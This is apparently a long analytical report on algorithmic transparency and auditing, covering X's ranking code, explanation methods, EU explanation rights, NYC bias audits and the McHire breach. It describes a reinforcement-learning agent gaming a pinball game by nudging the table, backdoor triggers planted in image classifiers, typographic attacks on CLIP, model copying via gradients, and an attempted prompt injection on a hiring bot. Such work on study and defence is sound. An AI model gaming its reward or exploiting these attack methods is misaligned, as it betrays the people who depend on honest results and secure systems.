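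The code X released in January 2026 left out, "for security reasons", some ranking weights that it had disclosed in 2023. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that in 2023 a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75. Yet the August release included the parameters that weigh different signals, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. If secrecy about the weights had been essential to the platform's security, X would presumably have kept them secret in August, or at least explained what had changed.

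The move to a Grok-based model matters more than the weights for anyone looking for vulnerabilities. X's programmers have removed every hand-designed feature and most of their rules of thumb, according to the documentation for the May release (X, 2026). The model now uses a user's past likes, shares and replies to predict how that user will react to each post. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the old version had simply counted likes and shares. Narayanan's account suggests a smaller change, because the 2023 formula already used predicted reactions. But more of the decision now takes place inside one large model, where reading the code is of little help. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also questions whether the release makes things clearer, because Grok's role is uncertain.

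A reader of the January 2026 code could not have established whether the 2023 flaw was still there, although one developer had found it in a day by reading the code in 2023. Blocks, mutes and reports still matter in the new system, because the model predicts how likely a user is to do each of these, and a high probability lowers the post's score. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* adds that the model takes account of the accounts a user has previously blocked or muted. X's documentation does not list a separate reputation score, but an organised group might still be able to harm an account if the group's blocks taught the model to expect blocks from other people. Whether this would work depends on the training data and the full model.

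John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the January release gave people the false impression that they could use it for auditing. The later releases partly address this problem. Outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system themselves before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This kind of test can uncover weaknesses in the design, such as a way for coordinated accounts to influence the predictions, but not a backdoor or poisoned data in X's own model, because the researchers' copy would have learned from different data. Attackers can also train a copy and practise on it without X noticing.

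The August release also included a tool that shows people whether X has attached labels to their account or posts that could limit their reach. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that X wants people to be able to check for themselves whether the platform is limiting them. The tool could help someone whose posts X had labelled by mistake. A spammer could also use it to learn which posts attract a label and adjust the next ones, much as explanations of individual decisions can reveal the rules behind them. For now, X offers the tool only to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. These conditions make it harder to create new accounts just to test the filters.

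### Whether disclosure favours attackers or defenders

The classic argument for openness in security is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The principle limits secrecy to the key because attackers are likely to learn the method eventually, and a key is much easier to replace.

Twitter's reputation score did not meet Kerckhoffs's standard, because its only protection against organised blocking was that attackers might not know that blocks counted, and some apparently did. A ranking system also has nothing quite like a key. The company can change the weights quickly, as it could a key, but doing so alters everyone's feed. To meet the standard, Twitter should have redesigned the score so that a group of hostile accounts could not do much damage even if they had read the code.

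Such a redesign is difficult. Twitter could look for accounts that act together and ignore their signals, but if it published its exact test for coordination, attackers could space out their blocks to avoid detection. A company may therefore have good reason to publish its ranking rules but keep its detection methods private. X did roughly this in August 2026, when it withheld the systems that predict rule violations so that spammers couldn't evade them. The separation is not very clear, though, because the May release had already included code for detecting spam and enforcing some of X's rules.

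Flaws in Twitter's code were harder for outsiders to fix than flaws in Linux, the open-source operating system that Musk cited when he argued for publication. Someone in the Linux community who finds a programming error can usually write a correction that leaves the program's purpose intact, and users can then install it. Outsiders could suggest changes to Twitter's code, but only Twitter could deploy them. There was also no obvious line of code to correct. Twitter used the same signals that attackers abused to identify posts people disliked, so any remedy would probably have made the ranking somewhat worse in ordinary use. Models that learn from users' behaviour often have this problem, and publishing a flaw is riskier when defenders can't fix it quickly.

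Narayanan accepts that people might use the code to promote some accounts and suppress others, but he denies that this is a reason for secrecy in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and make their ranking more resistant to it. He adds that this was hard for Twitter, which had let so many engineers go. His argument is persuasive for a company that has the staff to respond, but if a company publishes its rules and then ignores the reports, attackers get most of the benefit.

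The harm from gaming also depends on how easily people can fake whatever the rule rewards. Suppose the CV-screening company announces that a language certificate raises an applicant's score. Some applicants will earn a certificate, which is good for the employer, and the company can ask for proof to catch most of those who invent one. If it announces instead that certain phrases raise the score, applicants can simply paste them in, and the score soon becomes useless. On Twitter, anyone who controlled many accounts could easily generate blocks. Publishing the rule was therefore a risk, but keeping it secret offered little protection because the same people could discover it by experiment.

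Secrecy also hinders defenders. Narayanan regards the missing safety code as a significant omission because platforms increasingly reduce the reach of borderline posts without telling anyone. If a classifier had a weakness that let people get an innocent account suppressed, outsiders could not find it by reading the public code. A company can reduce this problem by showing the withheld parts to a few outsiders in confidence, as happens in commissioned code reviews. X did something similar when it gave researchers early access to its August code, although that code was about to become public.

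## What explanations of a model's decisions reveal

Reading source code helps little when most of a decision takes place inside a trained model, as with the Grok-based ranking on X. Explanation methods are meant to fill that gap. Some estimate which parts of an input affected the output, while others search inside the model for the patterns its components respond to.

An explanation can expose a vulnerability by showing that a model relies on something an attacker can control. It can also help attackers copy the model or learn about the people in its training data.

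### How feature attribution works

Suppose the CV-screening company replaced its language model with a simple formula. Every applicant starts with 30 points, gains 4 for each year of relevant experience and 10 for a language certificate, and loses 2 for each month out of work. The pass mark is 50. One applicant has five years of experience, a certificate and a six-month gap.

| Input | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
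|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 5 | +4 | +20 |
| Language certificate | 1 | +10 | +10 |
| Months out of work | 6 | −2 | −12 |

The contributions add up to 18. With the starting 30 points, the applicant scores 48, two short of the pass mark.

The weight is how much the score changes when an input goes up by one. In more complicated models the equivalent is the gradient, and many attribution methods report some version of it. The contribution is how much of this applicant's score comes from that input. The company could use either to write an explanation. It might tell the applicant that the gap lowered their score by 12 points, or that they would have passed with a gap of five months.

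In this formula the weights are the same for everyone, but in a neural network the features that matter can differ from one input to the next. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The paper's method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output and passes it backwards, dividing it among the neurons of each layer until every input has a share. The shares add up to the output. For a photograph, colouring each pixel according to its share produces a heatmap.

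The size of an input's contribution to a decision doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit it. Suppose the formula also gave 3 points each time the phrase "team player" occurred. On an honest CV that used the phrase once, its contribution would be smaller than any in the table, and an engineer might ignore it. An applicant who repeated it twenty times in white text would gain 60 points. To find a vulnerability in an attribution, somebody has to work out how easily an attacker could change each input, and by how much.

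### A classifier that recognised horses by a tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two programs that sort photographs into categories such as horse, car and person: a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both had excellent accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. The network's heatmap of a horse picture highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap marked the lower left corner as most relevant, where a tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

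The team then tested whether the tag mattered. When they cut it out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's decision became much weaker, while the network's barely changed. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from car to horse. An attacker could also add a tag, so the classifier's reliance on it is a vulnerability, although the researchers were investigating whether the models had learned anything valid about horses. They call such behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a real horse that seemed to understand human language but was watching the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

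The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem, and people who used the collection had not noticed the tags, since hardly anyone looks through thousands of pictures one by one. Inspecting heatmaps one by one is also slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps, and a person has to look at only a few from each group. The program found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two on the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

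The program also found a flaw in the neural network, which had looked like the sound model. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the edges of non-square ones. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The researchers had missed this flaw when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye.

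In a third case, the weakness was in the software around the model. A network that played a pinball video game scored above human level, yet its heatmaps didn't highlight the flippers. The team watched the games and saw the network nudging the virtual table to score without limit, which the game's tilt penalty didn't prevent.

In all these cases, the odd feature was present in the inputs the researchers examined, and they could recognise it as irrelevant once they saw it on a heatmap. But an attacker's trigger is usually absent from ordinary data.

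### How written labels mislead CLIP

In 2021, a team at OpenAI studied individual neurons in CLIP, the company's model that matches images with text (Goh, Olah and colleagues, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). They generated images that made a neuron respond as strongly as possible, and looked up the existing pictures it responded to most. This kind of work requires white-box access, for reasons that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail.

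Many of CLIP's neurons responded to an idea in any form. One reacted to a photograph of a spider, the comic-book character Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". This response to written text was also a weakness. A neuron associated with finance responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, and the team used written dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels often caused misclassifications too. OpenAI describes this as an attack that requires only pen and paper.

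It isn't entirely clear how much the study of neurons contributed to the discovery that written labels could fool CLIP. According to the paper's contribution statement, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. Once the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed research into attacks with written labels, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked. An alert developer might have found the same weakness by testing pictures that contained writing. Studying the neurons did show why the attack worked and which words or symbols would push the model towards a particular answer.

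Searching neuron by neuron also misses some of what a model has learned. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They believe the information is spread across the model in a less obvious form. A search like this could miss a backdoor in the same way.

When OpenAI published the weakness, it also released the weights of two versions of CLIP and a catalogue of images for every neuron in one of them. Other researchers could use these to look for more weaknesses, and so could attackers.

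### Tests on planted flaws

Successes like these do not show how often explanations miss a flaw, because nobody knows how many flaws a real model has. Researchers have therefore planted flaws in models and checked whether explanation tools reveal them.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier with 1,000 categories. Four were triggered by a small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiley face, and four by a change of style, such as giving the image the texture of elephant skin. The other four were triggered by an everyday object. For example, any picture containing a fork was meant to be classified as a cicada. To plant each pasted or style trigger, they altered 1 in 3,000 training images. These triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test images, while the everyday objects worked on 31%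 to 43%. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers gave 16 attribution tools a large advantage by supplying images that already contained a pasted trigger. They then measured how well the area each tool highlighted matched the trigger. Most of the tools did little better, if at all, than an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using the model.

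Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that don't need an example of the trigger. These generate or search for images that push the model towards a chosen answer, since such images may resemble the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the results and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. With the best tools, people did better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but no tool helped them succeed more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing people the results of all nine tools together gave the highest score, though the lead was not statistically significant.

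Finding backdoors in practice would probably be harder. The researchers knew which wrong answer each backdoor produced, so they could direct the tools at one category out of 1,000, and the participants had a list that included the right trigger. Casper and colleagues note that planted backdoors tend to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, which makes them easier to find than ordinary bugs. They also used visible triggers, although the most worrying backdoors in security have triggers that people can't see.

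Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted flaws more like the horse tag. They altered training images so that models would learn a false cue (a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). In one case, they put the tag on all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to associate the tag with that age group. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue changed its answer to the linked category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

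When the researchers knew about a visible cue and chose images that contained it, attribution methods usually highlighted it. The methods were much less reliable with the blurred background. They also raised false alarms by highlighting the hospital tag in models that did not use it. The team compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. In a task on dog breeds, flawed models scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, and sound models between 0.73 and 0.81. With plain gradients, the sound model's heatmap matched the ideal slightly better than the flawed model's (0.76 versus 0.71). An engineer could not have told from a highlighted tag which of the two models she had.

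If the engineer doesn't know about the cue, she may have only images without it. On such images, the heatmaps of flawed and sound models had a similarity of just 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods, so the flaw did affect the heatmaps. But she would have only one model, so she couldn't make this comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a cue that isn't in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had not been warned about false cues gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them a little warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group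 used a method that measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the model's answer, so it can reveal a false cue only if somebody already suspects it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation methods on false cues that the user does not know about, and argues that some methods may be effective. Explanations could well contain the information needed to detect such cues, since the heatmaps of flawed and sound models do differ. But it is harder for a person with only one model to notice the flaw, and the results of Adebayo and colleagues are discouraging. Both planted-flaw studies used image classifiers, so their figures are a poor guide to how often newer tools find flaws in language models.

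For the CV-screening service, explanations are most likely to reveal the hidden text. If a recruiter asked why a weak application had ranked first, a good attribution would point to words that she couldn't see on the page. The backdoor is harder to find, because the company would have to explain the decision on a CV that contained the trigger, and explaining one decision proves nothing about the others. The flawed file-loading library and the weak password are outside the model, so no explanation of its decisions would reveal them. People can also manipulate explanations, as several studies cited by Adebayo and colleagues show.

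### Copying a model through its explanations

An explanation that helps an engineer understand a model also helps a rival copy it. The simplest case is a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where x is a list of d inputs, w is the list of their weights, and b is the starting value. The formula for scoring CVs has three inputs, with weights of 4, 10 and −2, and a starting value of 30.

Someone who sees only scores has d + 1 unknowns to solve for, and each score provides one equation, so they need d + 1 queries, or four for the CV formula. But the gradient of a linear model is w, so a single gradient explanation reveals all d weights. If the score comes with it, they can find the starting value by subtraction. The applicant above scored 48, of which 18 came from the inputs, so the starting value is 30. This saves only three queries for the CV formula, but it would save 1,000 for a model with 1,000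 inputs.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to small neural networks. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons has dh + h unknown numbers. A score reveals one number, while a gradient can reveal d. By this count, recovering the 78,500 unknowns in a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons would take roughly a hundred gradients or 78,500 scores. Milli and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the weights, the number of gradient queries needed grows only slightly faster than h and does not depend on d.

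They also ran experiments on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (objects and animals). They trained a copy to match either the original model's answers alone or its answers and gradients together.

| Model copied | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries with answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, copied to 95% accuracy | MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
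| The same type of network | CIFAR10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger networks, copied to 75% accuracy | CIFAR10 | About a tenth as many | Not a fixed number |

Copying the one-layer model without gradients took 784 queries rather than 785 because the model had no bias term. Attackers could also use random noise instead of realistic images. With noise as input, Milli and colleagues copied the MNIST convolutional network to 84% accuracy using 10 gradient queries, while 10,000 queries without gradients produced a copy that was only 71% accurate. Smoothing the gradients, which makes heatmaps easier to read, made practically no difference to the attack.

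Milli and colleagues conclude that a company offering standard heatmaps through an online service would effectively give away its model. This seems right for small models. For the larger ones, VGG11 and ResNet-18, the advantage shrank to a factor of ten, and both are small compared with a modern language model. The attack also requires exact numbers for every input. An applicant told that a gap in employment lowered their score gets far less information.

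The screening service's detailed scores already let a customer build a copy of its model, and numerical explanations would make this easier. The company could reduce the risk by giving applicants explanations in words and keeping the exact figures for its engineers. Limiting queries would help less against an attacker with gradients than against one who sees only scores, because the attacker with gradients needs so few queries.

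### Identifying people in the training data

Explanations can also make membership inference easier. The CV-screening service's training data consists of past applications, so an attacker who confirmed that a colleague's CV was in it would learn that the colleague had once applied for another job.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), by Shokri and colleagues, was the first extensive analysis of this risk. It found that gradient-based explanations leak information about whether a person's data was used to train the model. A model usually fits its training examples closely and places them well inside the right category, where small changes to the input hardly affect the answer. Small changes matter more for a new example nearer the boundary between categories. The numbers in a gradient explanation, which measure the effect of such changes, therefore tend to vary less for people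 who were in the training data, and an attacker can use the difference to guess who was.

How much an explanation leaks depends on the model and the type of explanation. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, identifies overfitting as a main cause of leaks. An overfitted model fits its training examples so closely that it treats them differently from new ones. *SoK* (2026), a later overview of privacy attacks through explanations, reports that layer-wise relevance propagation and another refined method generally leaked less than raw gradients. Some attacks also require more access than an outsider would have. One attack in *SoK* measures each record's influence on its own prediction, which requires privileged information about the model and its training.

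Developers sometimes explain a complicated model by training a simple one, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. The review describes experiments by Naretto and colleagues in which membership inference succeeded more often against these imitations than against the original models. Publishing a simple imitation of a secret model could therefore make it easier to tell whose data the secret model was trained on.

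Explanations can leak more than membership. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists attacks that use explanations to reconstruct faces, infer a person's race or gender, and recover the private inputs behind an explanation. Researchers demonstrated the last of these on leading commercial machine-learning platforms. The paper also describes defences based on differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. This noise protects individuals in the data, but Milli and colleagues doubted whether it would also stop someone from copying a model through its explanations.

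### What EU law requires an explanation to contain

In the European Union, people have a legal right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The leading case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, under a provision of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

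On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Under the full judgment, *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), a detailed description of every step would not be enough either, and a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

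The judgment also states that the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which determines what an explanation has to cover. A rejected job applicant could use one to show that the CV-screening service had misread a date or counted parental leave as unemployment. She does not need to know what would happen if somebody else submitted a CV with hidden text, so the company would not have to tell her. The right also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it might not apply if an employer's recruiters genuinely reviewed the ranked list before rejecting anyone.

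An explanation has to be accurate even for that purpose. The Austrian court that referred the case found that the information Dun & Bradstreet had supplied contradicted the facts. It suggested that the customer was creditworthy, while the actual assessment had found the opposite. This would have misled anyone who used the information to look for a vulnerability.

The kind of explanation that the court suggests does reveal a little about the model. An applicant who is told that they would have been accepted with a gap of five months instead of six learns one point on the boundary between acceptance and rejection. *DeepLeak* cites research on using such explanations to copy models. A single applicant would learn little from one explanation, but a group who compared theirs, or an attacker who submitted many invented CVs, could learn much more.

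Companies can object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but they cannot simply refuse to give one. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much to disclose. The authority or court may therefore see more of the system than the individual does, but it has no duty, when settling a dispute about access, to test whether the system would withstand an attack.

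## What fairness and compliance audits check

A law, a standard or a contract sets the criteria for an algorithmic audit, and those criteria largely determine what the auditor can find. For example, audits under New York City's law on hiring software consist mostly of simple arithmetic.

### The impact ratio in New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers there from using automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists what an audit must contain. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

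The main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate among the groups compared. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and a tool selects 30 women and 40 men for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

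The invented CV-screening service scores applicants and leaves the selection to a recruiter, so its auditor would instead use the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. If all 200 applicants have different scores, 100 are above the median. Suppose these are the 30 women and 40 men from before, plus the next 15 women and 15 men in the ranking. The totals of 45 women and 55 men give an impact ratio of 0.82. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, so the same ranking would raise concern under the first formula but not the second.

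DCWP sets no minimum ratio for passing. In one of its worked examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and DCWP does not call this a failure. An employer that publishes such a ratio has met the audit requirement, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

### Why the ratio misses all five weaknesses

None of the five weaknesses in the CV-screening service has to change its impact ratio.

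Suppose five women and five men hide text in their CVs and rise from below the median to above it, displacing five honest women and five honest men. There are still 45 women and 55 men above the median, so the ratio is still 0.82. If all ten cheats were men and displaced the same applicants, there would be 40 women and 60 men above the median, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. The auditor would report a larger gap between the sexes but could not tell from the figures that hidden text had caused it.

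The rule requires auditors to analyze data from the tool's actual use, and allows test data only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant result. If nobody has used the backdoor's trigger, it will not be in the real data. Even if one applicant has used it, a single high score would hardly affect the rates.

An intruder could use the flawed file-loading library or the weak administrator password to steal every CV without changing any scores. A customer could also copy the model without changing any scores. If the customer submitted thousands of invented CVs to copy it, they might leave a trace in the audit, because the auditor has to report how many people had an unknown sex or race, and the invented CVs could raise that number. But an auditor looking for bias would probably treat them as missing data.

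The calculations the rule requires are a minimum, so an auditor could agree to test security as well. But neither the employer nor the company that sells the tool has to pay for security testing.

The published summaries give attackers little help because they contain only group totals and rates, but they can reveal something about individuals in very small groups. DCWP's scoring example has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median. If all four had, anyone who knew that one of them had applied would have learned that he scored above the median. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but this group makes up 2.4%.

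### Weak enforcement of the hiring law

Local Law 144 audits can also miss problems within their own scope. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had identified one case of non-compliance in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

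DCWP relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. According to the comptroller, DCWP also didn't use its workbook for judging possible violations or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

Officials only had to compare a short list of requirements with a published document. If they missed most of the problems the comptroller saw, an employer cannot treat a lack of complaints from the city as evidence that an audit was sound. DLA Piper reports that DCWP has agreed to use more interviews and tool demonstrations. These should help officials learn how a tool works, but a demonstration of normal use is unlikely to reveal what an attacker could do.

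### A Dutch audit that included access controls

Auditors can find security weaknesses when their criteria cover them. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the national government spends money and carries out policy, developed a framework for auditing algorithms. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) lists the framework's five parts: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, ethics, and general IT controls, such as those for access and back-ups.

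The court then applied the framework to nine algorithms, each from a different government organisation. Some did simple jobs, such as sending traffic fines to the right address, while others helped decide who received housing benefit or was medically fit to drive. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that only three met all the basic requirements. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

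The court found that weak general IT controls put three organisations at risk: the agency that gave businesses financial support during the pandemic, the tax administration's benefits department and the Social Insurance Bank, which assesses state pensions. It warned that unauthorised access could corrupt or destroy data. Two other organisations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

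A bias audit would have missed all of these security problems. An organisation that doesn't know who has access cannot reliably remove people who should no longer have it. If the court audited the CV-screening service the same way, it would ask for a list of administrators and might find the weak password while checking how they log in. It would be less likely to find the hidden text or the backdoor, because a model can have either weakness even when its owner controls access perfectly.

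The court also found problems unrelated to attackers. For instance, the police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. An algorithm could therefore fail the audit and still be secure, so anyone interested in security needs the individual findings.

### Why audits missed the flaws in McHire

McHire is the recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai that collects their contact details and gives them a personality test. In June 2025, security researchers Carroll and Curry found serious flaws in the site after a few hours' work (*Would you like an IDOR with that*, 2025). They report that they first tried a prompt injection on Olivia, which failed because the bot seemed limited to preset replies. The flaws they found were in the ordinary software around the bot.

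Paradox had left a test account open with the password "123456". After logging in, the researchers found that the software also did not check whether users were allowed to see the records they requested. Someone with access to one test restaurant could therefore read what applicants to other restaurants had told the bot.

Carroll and Curry estimated that more than 64 million people were affected. They seem to have based this on how the system numbered its records, so the number of people could be much lower. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) states that most of the records contained no personal information. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which included names, email addresses and phone numbers. Paradox is confident that nobody else had used the account since 2019. It disabled the account within two hours of the researchers' report and fixed the second flaw soon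 afterwards.

Paradox had passed several audits and tests before this.

| Audit or test | What it examined | Why it may have missed the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II audits, announced in February 2019 | How the company managed information security, and whether its controls worked | Paradox held its contractors to lower standards, and the test account may not have existed yet |
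| Annual penetration tests | Whether testers could break in | Paradox has not explained this |
| Bias audit for Local Law 144, completed in April 2025 | Rates for different groups of candidates | Security was outside its criteria |

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II report gives an independent auditor's opinion on how well a company's controls worked over a period. Paradox (2019) told customers they could have peace of mind when it announced that it had completed both audits. Krebs on Security (2025) asked how the company had passed with such poor passwords. Paradox replied that, at the time, it had not held contractors to the same security standards as its own staff.

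This answer is incomplete, because Paradox did not say that a contractor had set up the test account. Another explanation is that Paradox may well have created the account after the auditors had finished. Communications of the ACM reports that Paradox created it in 2019, and the company announced the audits on 19 February of that year. An audit of a company's procedures can also be accurate when it is done and out of date a month later.

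Neither explanation accounts for why the penetration tests, which took place every year while the account existed, all missed the issue, as Paradox acknowledges they did. The testers may have been told to examine only certain parts of the site, or they may not have had a login, without which they would have had little chance of finding the second flaw. Customers who knew only that Paradox commissioned annual tests could not have known what the testers were allowed to try.

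Paradox commissioned the bias audit from the auditing company Holistic AI and received it ten weeks before the researchers' report, according to Paradox's *Ethical AI*. A bias auditor had no reason to examine the test account.

Paradox called the incident isolated, but Krebs on Security found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam, also in June 2025. Many were weak or reused, and the developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for several large customers' accounts. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger form of login since 2020. But the stolen data included the developer's recent credentials for that login system.

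Carroll and Curry could not find a public contact for reporting security problems to Paradox and had to email people at random. Outsiders could have spotted this warning sign without any testing, and the automatic checks that Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose for system cards could have caught it. Paradox has since published a contact address and announced a bug bounty programme.

### Security gaps in AI governance frameworks

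An auditor who wants to cover more than bias can take criteria from a published framework for managing AI risks. The best known in the United States is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that the framework is voluntary, that NIST is revising it, and that "secure and resilient" is one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such frameworks can also have legal weight. Colorado's original AI law, which the state replaced in 2026, let companies use NIST's framework as a basis for a legal defence.

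Security is therefore in scope, but the framework does not specify how to test it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) points out that NIST's framework offers general guidance but no mechanism for turning evidence about a system into a reproducible security result. This criticism supports the paper's case for its own mechanism, but it is fair because two auditors could follow NIST's guidance on the same CV-screening service and reach different conclusions about whether it was secure.

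*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tried to measure such gaps in NIST's framework, ALTAI (an EU checklist for trustworthy AI), and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Five researchers read the documents line by line and noted every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it exactly as written. They discarded concerns they could not agree on. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the remaining concerns, mostly the more serious ones, and the team dropped any that fewer than three experts accepted.

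This left 136 concerns. Some are directly relevant to security. For example, the researchers found that the ICO toolkit only suggests that organisations map where their data goes, and that NIST's guidance is often unclear on how to retire components from other companies. Paradox's test account shows what can happen when a company forgets to retire something. Other concerns have little to do with attackers, such as the complaint that the ICO doesn't define "easy to understand". Several of the real cases in the paper, including an unfair system for predicting exam grades, were failures that involved no attacker.

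The team rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two to get a risk score. It also calculated a "compliance-security gap", which it defined as the share of concerns rated high or extremely high.

| Framework | Concerns | Average risk score (maximum 20) | Reported gap | Gap according to the paper's own counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 10.54 | 69% | 63% (49 of 78) |
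| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 75% | 61% (17 of 28) |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 80% | 63% (19 of 30) |

The last two columns should match. The paper may have used different cut-offs in different places, but it gives a third figure for NIST, 56%, elsewhere. The three frameworks are almost equal on the paper's own counts, which don't support the apparent ranking.

The gap would be a poor measure even if the figures agreed. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* describes it as the share of risks that a framework leaves unaddressed, but calculates it as the share of identified problems that the researchers considered serious. A framework with a single serious flaw would have a gap of 100%, while one with ten serious flaws and ten minor ones would have a gap of 50%. The risk scores have a similar weakness. An unlikely but complete data breach scores the same (1 × 4) as a likely but negligible fault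 (4 × 1), though most companies would worry far more about the breach.

The researchers acknowledge in the study that their ratings depend on judgement and that they made no allowance for concerns they had missed. They also assessed each framework on its own, whereas a company would normally have other security rules. Their list of vague passages is more useful than the scores because an auditor could use it to decide what to test wherever a framework requires only "appropriate" measures or "acceptable" limits.

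### Audit-washing and the case for narrow audits

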